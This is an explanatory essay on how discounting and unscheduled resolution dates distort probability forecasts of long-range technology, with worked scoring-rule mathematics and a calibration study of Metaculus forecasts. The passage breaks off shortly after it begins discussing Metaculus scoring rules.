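# How time preference and time-to-event affect probability judgements about long-range technology forecasts

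## Belief, value and time: the concepts needed

Long-range technology forecasting means assigning probabilities to developments that may be decades away, such as commercial fusion power or a machine that can do most human jobs. The probabilities come from surveys of experts, tournaments in which people earn points for accurate forecasts, and markets in which people trade bets. In each case the outcome won't be known for a long time, and the wait itself may affect the resulting probabilities. People generally value a reward less the later it comes. They may also think about distant years differently from near ones, even when no reward is at stake.

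### One question, three numbers

A forecaster's believed probability is the chance she gives an event after thinking about it, such as a 40 percent chance that a given technology will exist by 2060. Nobody else can observe this probability.

A forecaster's reported probability is the figure others see, such as the one she writes on a survey form or enters on a forecasting site. She may have reasons to report a figure higher or lower than the one she believes. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, cite experiments in which people misstated their probabilities to hedge against a loss, and research on contests in which forecasters gain by standing out from the crowd or by staying close to it.

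If she trades on her belief, the price she will pay is a third number. Suppose a ticket pays $100 at the end of 2060 if the technology exists by then, and nothing otherwise. At the end of 2026, the payment is 34 years away. If she could earn 3 percent a year elsewhere, $100 in 2060 is worth about $36.60 to her now, and a 40 percent chance of it is worth about $14.60. Ignoring her attitude to risk, that is the most she would pay. Someone who read that price as a probability would conclude that she gives the technology about a 15 percent chance, when she gives it 40 percent.

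Impatience lowers what a forecaster will pay for a ticket that pays out late, but it gives her no reason to change her belief. It can change the probability she reports only if something she wants, such as points or money, depends on the report and arrives at a date that matters to her.

### Time preference and discount rates

Time preference means valuing a reward less the later it comes, and the discount rate is the yearly rate at which the delayed reward loses value. In their review *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use "time discounting" more broadly, for any reason to care less about a later outcome, including doubt that it will come. They use "time preference" only for preferring to have the good thing sooner.

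The standard model, exponential discounting, multiplies the value of a reward k years away by 1/(1 + ρ)^k, where ρ is the discount rate, so each extra year reduces the value by the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting instead uses a factor such as 1/(1 + αk), where the constant α sets how steeply value falls, and each extra year reduces the value by a smaller proportion than the last. If ρ and α are both 0.1, $100 due in one year is worth $90.91 now under either formula, but $100 due in 34 years is worth $3.91 under the exponential formula and $22.73 under the hyperbolic one.

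Short-run choices fit the hyperbolic shape better. When Richard Thaler asked people in 1981 how much money later would be as good as $15 now, the median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply average yearly rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. Some people also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, a reversal that is inconsistent with any constant discount rate. But when Frederick and colleagues set aside the studies with horizons of a year or less, they found no sign that discount rates kept falling as the horizon grew, a finding that is more useful for long-range forecasting.

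People also discount steeply when the money is real. During a reduction of the US armed forces, more than 60,000 service members could choose between a lump sum and yearly payments. The two options were equal in value at a discount rate of about 17.5 percent, while the market interest rate was 7 percent. Over half of the officers and more than 90 percent of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum.

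Figures like these overstate pure impatience to an unknown degree, because people nearly always have some doubt that a delayed payment will arrive. In an experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, 82 percent of respondents preferred 100 florins immediately to 110 florins in a month. When each sum came with only a 50 percent chance of payment, 39 percent chose the earlier one. Much of the immediate sum's appeal seems to have come from its certainty. A measured discount rate can therefore partly reflect a belief about probability, and a market price can likewise partly reflect a discount rate.

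In principle, a judgement about how likely a future event is can be separated from a judgement about how much it matters. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two questions that people tend to merge: whether predictions about the far future are less likely to be correct, and whether a correct prediction should count for less because it concerns the far future. In his example, someone might reasonably expect a remedy for radiation to exist in 400 years, and so think deaths from an escape of radiation then much less likely than deaths from an escape next year. That judgement about likelihood does not support the claim that such deaths would matter less if they did happen.

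Philosophers still disagree about how much weight future people should get. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, observes that moral philosophers broadly agree on a rate of zero for pure time preference, but suggests that they may have neglected reasons that depend on a person's own relation to those affected. However, caring nothing for people alive in 2060 would not be a reason to think the technology less likely to exist by then.

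Parfit added that the two kinds of discount do not always increase together, since many predictions are more likely to be true of the further future. One example is the prediction that a technology will exist by a given date, because choosing a later date cannot lower its probability.

### Events without a date

Hoga and Lehmann distinguish "time-fixed" events from "time-varying" ones, or, more plainly, scheduled events from unscheduled ones. Elections, next quarter's economic growth and tomorrow's rainfall are scheduled, because everyone knows when the answer will be available. Wars, volcanic eruptions, insolvencies, inventions and technical breakthroughs are unscheduled.

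The question about 2060 concerns an unscheduled event. It can resolve yes on any day until the end of 2060, but it can resolve no only when the year ends, unless somebody first proves the technology impossible. Other questions can resolve early either way. For example, the question of whether a certain person will succeed a company's chief executive can resolve yes at any time, but it can also resolve no early if the candidate dies or the board appoints somebody else.

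A forecast of an unscheduled event involves two different lengths of time. The horizon is the time from the forecast to the last date the question covers, which is known in advance and is 34 years here. The time-to-event is the time from the forecast to the event itself. Nobody knows beforehand whether that will be five years or two hundred, or whether the event will happen at all.

Probabilities for such events also come in two forms. The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative probability is the chance that it happens at least once by a given date. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, takes an example from the US Geological Survey, which in 2008 published cumulative probabilities of large earthquakes in parts of California for the 30 years to 2038.

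To get from one form to the other, start with the chance that nothing happens. If the hazard rate is f a year, a year passes without the event with probability 1 − f. If the years are independent and f stays the same, T years pass without it with probability (1 − f)^T. The cumulative probability is the remainder:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

An event with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has a 9.6 percent chance of happening within 10 years, 22.2 percent within 25 years and 63.4 percent within 100 years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, gives the 100-year figure, with nuclear war as the event. Some people mistakenly add the yearly chances, which gives 100 percent for the century, or average them, which gives 1 percent.

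The formula can also convert a cumulative probability into an annual one. The Survey estimated that one area had a less than 10 percent chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 within 30 years, which is less than about 0.35 percent a year if the rate is constant. Lehmann treats this conversion as a stopgap and would prefer forecasters to give a separate probability for each year, since a single cumulative figure does not show how the risk is spread over the period.

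The assumption of a constant hazard rate is weak for technology. Progress may make a breakthrough more likely each year, so that the rate rises. A constant rate of 1 percent gives a 29 percent chance over 34 years, whereas 1 percent for the first ten years and 5 percent for the other 24 gives 74 percent. Independence between years can also fail. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the technology is impossible and that it has a 2 percent chance of arriving each year. Her chance for next year is 1 percent, but her chance for the century is 43 percent, well below the 63 percent that a constant 1 percent rate would give. Each year without the breakthrough is some evidence that it will never come, so she should lower her hazard rate over time. A long-range probability that looks too low for the yearly rate behind it may therefore reflect a compounding error or reasonable doubt about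 the rate, and the two figures alone are not enough to tell which.

### Judging and rewarding a probability

A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, about 30 percent of the events she gives a 30 percent chance happen, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Calibration is a property of a large set of forecasts. If she gives a technology a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2060, the outcome of that one question cannot show whether 40 percent was the right probability.

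A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. She lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to occasions when the event is more likely. Accuracy covers both calibration and discrimination, and is usually measured by scoring each forecast against what happened and averaging the scores.

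Glenn Brier introduced the best-known score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and worried that scoring systems encouraged "hedging" or "playing the system", where forecasters report something other than what they expect. The modern Brier score is (x − y)², where x is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Brier's original version added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it ranged from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.

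Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, split the average score into parts that match the qualities just described:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty here depends only on how often the event happened, not on the forecasts. In Brier's own example, with scores halved to fit the modern scale, rain fell on three of ten occasions, so uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecaster who said 30 percent every time would score exactly 0.21, with no miscalibration and no discrimination. One who said 20 percent every time would score 0.22, with the extra 0.01 due to miscalibration. The actual forecaster scored about 0.095, because substantial discrimination more than offset any miscalibration.

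Brier's score also answers the worry about playing the system. Let p be what the forecaster believes and x what she reports. She expects the event with probability p, in which case her penalty is (1 − x)², and its absence with probability 1 − p, in which case her penalty is x². Her expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p − 2px + x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on her report. The term before it is zero when x = p and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting exactly what she believes. A scoring rule is proper if an honest report is always at least as good as any other, and strictly proper if every other report is worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea to at least 1952 and the term to 1968.

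Plausible rules can fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between x and y, a forecaster who believed the probability was 40 percent would expect to lose 0.4 + 0.2x, so her best report would be zero. Among the rules that pass, the main alternative to Brier's is the logarithmic score, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It penalises misplaced certainty far more heavily. In a comparison of solar flare forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the Korean Space Weather Agency beat Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score but had an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which happens only when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then occurs.

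Reporting a probability slightly different from one's true belief adds little to the expected penalty. A forecaster who believes 40 percent and reports 45 raises her expected Brier penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425, about 1 percent, so a fairly weak outside motive could be enough to change her report. The proof also assumes that a penalty counts the same whenever it is applied. This assumption fails if she discounts later scores and the date of scoring depends on what happens.

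Time might distort a long-range forecast, or the evidence about how good such forecasts are, in five distinct ways:

- A forecaster who discounts later scores may shift her reported probability away from her belief, which is the time preference effect.
- The price of a bet may stand below the probability that traders believe in, because the buyer has to wait for the money.
- A distant event may feel less real than a near one, and so seem more or less likely than it is, even to somebody with nothing to gain from the answer.
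- A forecaster may give nearly the same probability for a short period as for a longer one, an error known as time-window insensitivity.
- A dataset may include events that happened early but leave out forecasts still waiting to resolve, and this surprisingly-early bias distorts the record of how well people forecast.

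## Why a forecaster who discounts gains by reporting early dates

Suppose a forecaster gets her score as soon as a question resolves. If the technology in the earlier example arrives in 2031, she gets her score that year, and if it never arrives, she waits until the end of 2060. Hoga and Lehmann found that if she cares less about later scores, she does best by overstating both the chance that the event happens and the chance that it happens soon.

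They assume that the event can happen at any time before a deadline, that the forecaster gets her score as soon as the question resolves, and that she values a score more the sooner it comes. They also assume that she is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares about her average score and not about how much it varies.

### A match that can end early

Alice and Bob are playing a best-of-three match, and Alice has won the first game. A forecaster has to give the probability that Alice wins the match. Alice can win in game two or game three, but Bob can win only in game three. So if the question resolves early, it resolves yes.

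Let X be 1 if Alice wins the match and 0 if she does not, so that its expected value E[X] is the forecaster's believed probability. T is the game in which Alice wins it, and G is the probability the forecaster reports. A score after game two is worth 1 + r times as much to her as a score after game three. Under Brier's rule, her expected penalty is

(1 + r) · P(T=2) · (1 − G)² + P(T=3) · (1 − G)² + (1 − E[X]) · G²

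P(T=2) and P(T=3) add up to E[X], so the first two terms combine into (E[X] + P(T=2)r)(1 − G)². The penalty is lowest where its slope is zero:

(E[X] + P(T=2)r)(1 − G) = (1 − E[X])G

Solving for G gives Hoga and Lehmann's formula:

G = (E[X] + P(T=2)r) / (1 + P(T=2)r)

If the forecaster does not discount, or if Alice cannot win in game two, G equals E[X] and the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. Otherwise G is higher than E[X], unless the forecaster was already certain that Alice would win.

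Suppose each game is a coin toss. Alice then has a 50 percent chance of winning the match in game two and a 25 percent chance of winning it in game three, or 75 percent in all. With r at 10 percent, the best report is 0.80/1.05, or 76.2 percent. If an early score counts double, the best report is 83.3 percent.

Discounting changes how much each kind of error matters to the forecaster. A report that is too low hurts her when Alice wins, which may happen early, when scores count for more, while one that is too high hurts her only when Bob wins, which always happens late. She therefore gains by reporting a higher number, although doing so cannot make Alice win sooner. In the 10 percent case this incentive is very weak, since moving from 75 to 76.2 percent cuts her expected discounted penalty by less than a tenth of 1 percent.

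The same result is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

reported odds = believed odds × (average weight of a yes ÷ average weight of a no)

Here "weight" means how much a score counts for the forecaster at the time she gets it. In the match, she believes the odds are 3 to 1, a yes has an average weight of about 1.067, and a no has a weight of 1, so she reports odds of 3.2 to 1, which is 76.2 percent again. The result is the same under any strictly proper scoring rule. A forecaster who gives extra weight to one outcome faces the same choice as a patient forecaster who believes that outcome is more likely, and under any such rule the patient forecaster does best, on average, by reporting her belief.

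### From whether to when

Many questions about technology ask for a date. The forecaster then supplies a whole curve G(t), giving for each time t up to the deadline τ the probability that the event has happened by then. Her believed curve is F(t). The usual penalty for such a curve is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ from 0 to τ of [G(t) − 1{t ≥ T}]² dt

T is now the time of the event, and 1{t ≥ T} is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) notes that this is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold, which here means every date. If a forecaster is certain that the event will happen in exactly seven years and it happens in four, she is completely wrong about every date in between, and her penalty is 3. If she had instead spread her probability evenly over ten years, her penalty would have been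 about 0.93.

Once the event happens, the answer for every later date is known too, so the organiser can compute the whole penalty at once. Hoga and Lehmann multiply it by e^(−rT), where r is now a continuously compounded yearly discount rate. Their Theorem 1 gives the curve with the lowest expected discounted penalty:

G(t) = F(t) · E[e^(−rT) | T ≤ t] / E[e^(−rT)]

The numerator is the average weight of a score in the cases where the event happens by time t, and the denominator is the average weight over all cases. Earlier scores weigh more, so the fraction is never below 1 and the reported curve never lies below the believed one. To form her report, the forecaster multiplies the probability she gives each possible date by the weight of a score on that date, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the event comes after the deadline or never, she gets her score at the deadline, so she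 gives all of that probability the deadline's weight.

The result can be derived one date at a time. For a given t, the expected discounted penalty is E[e^(−rT)(G(t) − 1{T ≤ t})²], which is smallest when G(t) equals the discounted share of cases in which the event has happened by t. That share is the right-hand side of the theorem. Hoga and Lehmann use the calculus of variations to prove the result for the whole curve at once, and they show that it holds for any discount function that never rises over time, including hyperbolic and exponential discounting.

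If the forecaster is certain that the event will happen before the deadline and thinks every moment equally likely, F(t) = t/τ and the theorem reduces to

G(t) = (1 − e^(−rt)) / (1 − e^(−rτ))

Suppose the deadline is 50 years away and the forecaster's discount rate is 3 percent. If she believes the event has a 50 percent chance of happening in the first 25 years, she should report 68 percent. She would then report an even chance of it happening within a little over 16 years, instead of 25.

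As r grows without limit, all the reported probability moves to the earliest date the event could happen. If that date is next Monday, an infinitely impatient forecaster would report that the event is certain to happen then, even if she believed the chance was one in a thousand. But if she knows the event cannot happen before the deadline, all her possible scores come at the same time, so she has no reason to misreport, however impatient she is.

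### How the distortion grows with the horizon

Take an event with a constant hazard rate of 2 percent a year and a forecaster with a discount rate of 3 percent. With h for the hazard rate, in continuous time, her believed probability at horizon τ is 1 − e^(−hτ), and the theorem gives

reported odds = h/(h + r) × (e^((h + r)τ) − 1)

| Horizon | Believed probability | Best report | Gap in percentage points | Odds multiplied by |
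|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| 10 years | 18.1% | 20.6% | 2.5 | 1.17 |
| 20 years | 33.0% | 40.7% | 7.8 | 1.40 |
| 50 years | 63.2% | 81.7% | 18.5 | 2.60 |
| 100 years | 86.5% | 98.3% | 11.9 | 9.23 |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures.) These are calculations from the theorem for a forecaster who cares only about her discounted score. Nobody has observed a forecaster behaving this way over 50 or 100 years.

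The gap widens at first because a longer horizon puts more time between an early yes and a no at the deadline. If the event in a one-year question happens, it comes on average about six months before the deadline, so discounting at 3 percent hardly matters. On a 100-year question, the average is about 66 years. The gap peaks at 18.7 points at a horizon of around 55 years, then shrinks because both probabilities are approaching 100 percent.

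Although the gap in percentage points shrinks, the factor in the last column keeps rising. At 100 years, the forecaster believes there is a 13.5 percent chance that the event will not have happened, but she reports 1.7 percent. Someone planning for the possibility that the technology never arrives would be misled more by her 100-year forecast than by her 50-year one.

For the technology with a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2060, her best report is 54.7 percent, assuming a constant hazard rate and a 3 percent discount rate. For a disaster that she gives a 1 percent chance over the same period, the report would go up to 1.7 percent, an increase of about 70 percent. In the ticket example, the same discounting lowered the price she would pay, because the ticket pays only when the technology arrives. Here it raises the probability she reports, because she receives a score either way and receives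 it sooner if the answer is yes.

The best report depends heavily on the discount rate. *Individual Discount Rates*, a meta-analysis of laboratory and field experiments, puts the average at 33 percent a year after correcting for selective publication. At that rate, with the same 2 percent hazard, a forecaster who believes the technology has an 18 percent chance of arriving within ten years would do best to report 57 percent. For arrival by 2060, the best report would be above 99.9 percent. A 33 percent rate is probably too high for such a long wait, since people discount most steeply over short delays.

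Economists often model this steepness as present bias, an extra reduction in the value of anything that is not immediate. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, estimate the reduction at about 6 percent for money and 25 percent for non-monetary rewards, on top of ordinary discounting. Points on a forecasting site are presumably more like the non-monetary rewards. Present bias of this kind hardly affects a forecast for 2060, because it cuts the value of a score in 2031 and of a score in 2060 by the same proportion, leaving the ratio of their weights unchanged. That ratio depends on the long-run discount rate, and strong impatience about this week's rewards is weak evidence about that rate.

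A forecaster may also discount late scores because she doubts she will ever see them. The site may close, or she may lose interest or die. If she puts the chance of this at 5 percent a year and adds it to a 3 percent discount rate, her best report for 2060 rises to 79 percent. This doubt affects her incentives in the same way as time preference, and over several decades it could easily account for more of her total discount than time preference does.

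### When the direction reverses

If the organiser asks whether Bob will win the match, the forecaster's best report falls below her belief. Only a loss can come early, so she gives extra weight to the cases in which Bob loses. With coin-toss games and r at 10 percent, she reports 23.8 percent instead of 25. Hoga and Lehmann give the example of whether Germany would win the 2018 football World Cup, a tournament in which a team can go out in any round but can win only in the final.

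For a technology, the equivalent question is whether it will still not exist at the end of 2060. The forecaster believes the probability is 60 percent and reports 45.3 percent, which implies the same 54.7 percent chance of arrival as before. Reversing the question therefore makes the reported number too low instead of too high, but the implied forecast is just as wrong.

Some questions, such as the earlier one about a chief executive's successor, can resolve early as either yes or no. For these, Hoga and Lehmann's theory predicts a distortion but not its direction, which depends on whether the forecaster expects a yes or a no to come sooner.

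Suppose two forecasters both believe there is a 30 percent chance that a certain company will be the first to sell fusion power, and both discount future gains at 3 percent a year. The first expects the company to take about 20 years if it succeeds, but thinks a rival could settle the question in about 10, so her best report is about 24 percent. The second expects the company to take about 10 years if it succeeds and a rival to take about 20, so her best report is about 37 percent. Averaging their reports would hide most of the distortion, but the errors may not cancel in other cases.

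A long wait does not by itself distort a forecast. If a forecaster is predicting who will win an election in four years, she gets her score at the same time whoever wins, so she discounts it equally in either case. She may put less effort into a forecast with such a distant reward, but she gains nothing by reporting a probability higher or lower than the one she believes.

Most earlier work on rewarding honest forecasts dealt with cases like this, which may be why the problem went largely unnoticed. Hoga and Lehmann found only one explicit mention of time preference in the earlier literature, in Chambers and Lambert's *Dynamic Belief Elicitation* (a 2018 working paper, published in *Econometrica* in 2021). Chambers and Lambert designed ways to get a person to reveal both a belief and how she expects that belief to change. In their leading example, a student forecasts whether she will pass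 a test, takes it, forecasts again, and then learns the result. Most of their schemes make all payments after the uncertainty has ended. They note that paying people at intermediate stages would mean taking their time preferences into account, which could complicate the task. The experimenter chooses when to pay in their schemes, but when a forecast of an unscheduled event is scored on resolution, the payment date depends on the event, so the difficulty is present from the start.

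### When the public supplies the weights

Even a patient forecaster can face the same distortion. In what Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma, the public tends to judge forecasts only after something extreme has happened, so a forecaster who always predicts disaster can look good. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in a case about the lack of a warning, although the Supreme Court later acquitted the scientists.

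Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part, while an "extremist" always added 2.5 to it, or two and a half standard deviations of the outcome. Across all outcomes, the perfect forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Among the most extreme 5 percent, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35. The reversal disappeared when most of the variation was predictable. Long-range technology forecasting is presumably closer to the unpredictable case.

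The mathematics is nearly the same as for discounting. If a weight w(y) multiplies a proper score when the outcome is y, and g(y) is the density the forecaster believes in, her best report is

f(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(z)g(z) dz

Setting the weight to e^(−rT) gives the discounting result for a smooth distribution. Hoga and Lehmann's theorem also covers the lump of probability at the deadline, which represents events that come later or never. They call the imbalance in the forecaster's dilemma external because public attention creates it, and the imbalance in their own model internal because it comes from the forecaster's preferences.

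An organiser with a special interest in extreme outcomes can still reward honesty, but only if the scoring weights are tied to the thresholds in the question and stay the same whatever happens. For example, the organiser can give extra weight to the part of a forecast about whether losses will exceed a certain amount. When Lerch and colleagues weighted their scores this way, the extremist again did far worse than the perfect forecaster.

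Discounting and uneven attention can both affect the same forecast. Suppose people are three times as likely to look up an old prediction if the technology has arrived as if 2060 passes without it. Discounting at 3 percent multiplies the forecaster's odds by about 1.8 and attention multiplies them by 3, so her best report rises from 40 to 78 percent. The factor of three is invented, but the example shows that uneven attention could easily matter more than impatience.

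### How far the premises hold

Under this theory, respondents have no reason to misreport in a survey that nobody will ever score. Many long-range figures come from such surveys, so the distortions in the table cannot simply be subtracted from them. Respondents may still be careless or mistaken, so the surveys are not necessarily accurate.

Hoga and Lehmann reply that evaluation is often informal. A public intellectual who predicts a breakthrough gains a reputation for insight as soon as it happens, and a manager may gain one among colleagues in the same way. This is plausible but much looser than the theorem. Reputation is not a strictly proper score, and a commentator who has missed several early dates may lose standing well before the final deadline. If people remember the successes but forget the missed dates, that uneven attention creates the incentive, and a perfectly patient commentator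 would have it too. Hoga and Lehmann also mention that experts may overstate a risk because people blame them more for an unexpected disaster than for a false alarm. This motive does not depend on when anyone checks the forecast.

Some forecasters will also resist the incentive because they want to be honest. Hoga and Lehmann cite evidence that people care a good deal about both being honest and being seen as honest. How much this helps depends on whether a forecaster's discomfort grows with the size of the misstatement. If any deliberate misstatement troubles her equally, she will tell the truth whenever the gain from misreporting is small enough. Her gain from reporting 54.7 percent instead of 40 percent for 2060 is about 8 percent of her expected discounted penalty, which is far more than in the match but still modest. If her discomfort instead grows with the square of the misstatement,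 as the Brier penalty does, she will report a figure between the two. Giving equal weight to honesty and to the score would lead her to report about 47 percent.

She must also notice the incentive. Hoga and Lehmann accept that forecasters may be partly unaware of it, and few people would work out the formula. Forecasters might still learn from experience that high reports on unscheduled events are rewarded. But a forecaster who answers questions about 2060 has little experience to learn from, because she will see very few of them resolve.

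Experiments support the idea that people respond to the incentives they can see, though not always in the way theory predicts. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022), experimenters told students the chance that a randomly drawn urn was red, then asked them to report that chance. Students had the best chance of winning an $8 prize if they reported the figure they had been given. When the true chance was 80 percent, an honest report gave an 84 percent chance of the prize and a report of 70 percent gave an 83 percent chance. Students who saw the details of these incentives misreported more often than students who did not, and tended to move their answers towards 50 percent. In another version, students saw the details only through feedback after each round, and false reports became more common over the rounds.

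These results count against the theorem as a prediction of behaviour. People seem to report more honestly when they are unaware of the incentives, and knowing the incentives does not reliably lead them to the best-scoring report. When Danz and colleagues removed the forecasting task and asked students to choose among the possible bets, most failed to choose the one with the best chance of winning. Reports also moved towards 50 percent, which raises low probabilities and lowers high ones, whereas discounting raises both for an event that can only happen early.

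Forecasting sites that award points on resolution fit the premises better than surveys do, but they can distort reports in other ways. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that the scoring rule on one such site, Good Judgment Open, was not proper. In some situations, a forecaster with correct beliefs could expect a better score by entering a much higher probability than she held, even if she did not discount. They also argue that cash prizes for the top few places in tournaments on Metaculus, another forecasting site, encourage people to distort their probabilities to improve their chances of placing. Inflated forecasts alone therefore do not show that forecasters discount. Hoga and Lehmann's test on Metaculus compares forecasts of unscheduled events with forecasts of scheduled ones. The same people make both for the same kind of points,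 but on scheduled events they cannot expect one answer to earn points sooner than the other.

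## Do real forecasters do this? The test on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can give a probability for questions such as whether Republicans will control the US Senate after an election. Its users compete mostly for points and reputation. When a question resolves, the site scores the forecasts with a version of the logarithmic rule and awards points. For a scheduled event, this happens shortly after the known date. For an unscheduled event, it happens soon after the event, or after the deadline if the event hasn't happened by then. So on questions about unscheduled events, a yes brings points sooner than a no, as the theory requires.

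Hoga and Lehmann could not observe what the forecasters believed, so they looked at calibration. If discounting leads people to overstate the probability of unscheduled events, those events should happen less often than forecast, and the shortfall should be larger than for scheduled events.

### Building the comparison

They took 2,005 yes-or-no questions, dating from the site's start in 2015 to August 2024, and classified each one by hand.

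| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | 775 | Will Apple announce a virtual reality headset at its 2023 developer conference? |
| Can resolve early only as yes | 798 | Will Ukraine sever the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024? |
| Can resolve early only as no | 197 | Will Germany win the 2018 World Cup? |
| Ambiguous, or can resolve early either way | 235 | Will Liverpool win the 2021–22 Premier League? |

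The main comparison is between the 775 scheduled questions and the 798 "unscheduled" questions, which could resolve early, but only as yes. Hoga and Lehmann left out 35 questions whose outcomes might still have been unknown in August 2024, to avoid the surprisingly-early bias that Lehmann had described.

Scheduled and unscheduled questions differed in their mix of topics. Elections accounted for 25.3 percent of forecasts on scheduled questions and 2.8 percent on unscheduled ones, and technology for 3.2 and 10.5 percent. If people are too optimistic about technology in general, that could look like an effect of timing. Hoga and Lehmann therefore used 80 topic labels to estimate how likely each question was to be unscheduled, and gave more weight to questions of the rarer type for their topic. If 80 percent of the questions on a topic are unscheduled, each scheduled one counts five times and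 each unscheduled one 1.25 times, so the two types carry equal total weight. This cannot work for labels that appear with only one type, such as "Microsoft" (always unscheduled) or "Liz Truss" (always scheduled), because there are no questions of the other type to compare them with.

Forecasters also choose which questions to answer, and the people drawn to elections may be better calibrated than the people drawn to wars, so Hoga and Lehmann compared each person with herself. They kept the 202 forecasters who had made at least 80 forecasts on scheduled events and 80 on unscheduled ones, covering at least 40 different events of each type. These people had made 215,581 forecasts in total. Hoga and Lehmann fitted one calibration line to each person's forecasts on scheduled events and another to her forecasts on unscheduled ones, then averaged the differences across all 202 people.

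### Unscheduled events happened less often than forecast

When forecasters gave an event a 25 percent chance, it happened 23.2 percent of the time if it was scheduled and 17.1 percent of the time if it was unscheduled. The forecasts were nearly right for scheduled events and about eight points too high for unscheduled ones.

With the within-person comparison and the topic weights, the average calibration lines were

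scheduled: frequency = −0.051 + 1.067 × forecast

unscheduled: frequency = −0.041 + 0.938 × forecast

The slope is 0.129 lower for unscheduled events than for scheduled ones. When the forecast rises by ten points, the frequency of unscheduled events rises by 1.3 points less, so the gap is widest for events that forecasters consider likely.

The lines can also be read in reverse, to compare forecasts for events that happened equally often. For events that happened 30 percent of the time, the typical forecast was 32.9 percent if they were scheduled and 36.4 percent if they were not. Forecasts were therefore 6.4 points too high for unscheduled events and 2.9 points too high for scheduled ones, where nobody could expect an early score. The 3.5-point difference could come from timing or from other differences between the two types of event.

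The slope difference hardly changed without the topic weights (−0.131). It was smaller but still clear when Hoga and Lehmann pooled all the forecasts instead of comparing each person's forecasts with one another (−0.095). It was also about as large for the most active forecasters as for the others. If people learned from experience that high forecasts are rewarded early, the most active forecasters should have shown the largest difference.

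Miscalibration added 0.0023 to the average Brier score on scheduled questions and 0.011 on unscheduled ones. These figures are average squared gaps between forecast and frequency, so the typical gaps were about 5 and 10 percentage points. Hoga and Lehmann calculate that removing the difference between the two kinds of question would improve accuracy by at least 3.5 percent, relative to the score of 0.25 that someone gets by always saying 50 percent. According to Metaculus, the site's median forecast had a much better score of 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021, and relative to that score the improvement would be about 8 percent.

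Hoga and Lehmann put the probability of a difference this large arising by chance below one in a thousand, which is probably too low. The 202 forecasters answered many of the same questions, so their results are not independent. A few surprises, such as a war that ended later than most people expected, would shift many of the results in the same direction. Even with 798 independent events, chance alone would typically move the overall frequency by a percentage point or two.

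### The gap looks too large for ordinary impatience

The theory also predicts the size of the gap. The average forecast in the study had a horizon of 227 days. Suppose that unscheduled events, when they happen, come on average halfway through that period, so forecasters get their points about 114 days sooner if the answer is yes than if it is no. Suppose also that forecasters discount at 33 percent a year, the average from the meta-analysis of discount rates, and that they take full advantage of the incentive. The last column below shows the forecasts they would then make, using their forecasts for equally common scheduled events as the starting point.

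| How often the events happened | Forecast if scheduled | Forecast if unscheduled | Discounting alone would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% | 34.9% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 57.7% | 53.8% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% | 72.2% |

Discounting at this rate explains a little over half of the gap in the first row and about a fifth of it in the last. Explaining the whole gap would require discount rates of about 65 percent a year in the first row and 340 percent in the last. The median forecast horizon was only 118 days, which would require even higher rates.

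Rates like these are not absurd for short waits, since the answers of Thaler's respondents implied similar ones. People may discount points on a website just as steeply over a few months, but that would be weak evidence about a 34-year wait.

The gap also doesn't have the shape that discounting would produce. Discounting multiplies the odds, so its effect in percentage points should shrink as a forecast approaches certainty. But Hoga and Lehmann found that unscheduled events happened at most 90 percent of the time, even when forecasters were almost sure of them. A forecaster who believed 90 percent would have to value an early score 11 times as much as a late one to report 99 percent.

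Hoga and Lehmann suspect that forecasters who cared only about their discounted scores would misreport far more than the study found, because real people value honesty and may not notice the incentive to misreport. At ordinary discount rates, these calculations suggest that such forecasters would misreport less than the study found, so something besides time preference probably explains part of the result.

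### What Metaculus rewards

The scoring rules are an obvious place to look for that something. They turn out to push forecasts of unscheduled events down, if anything.

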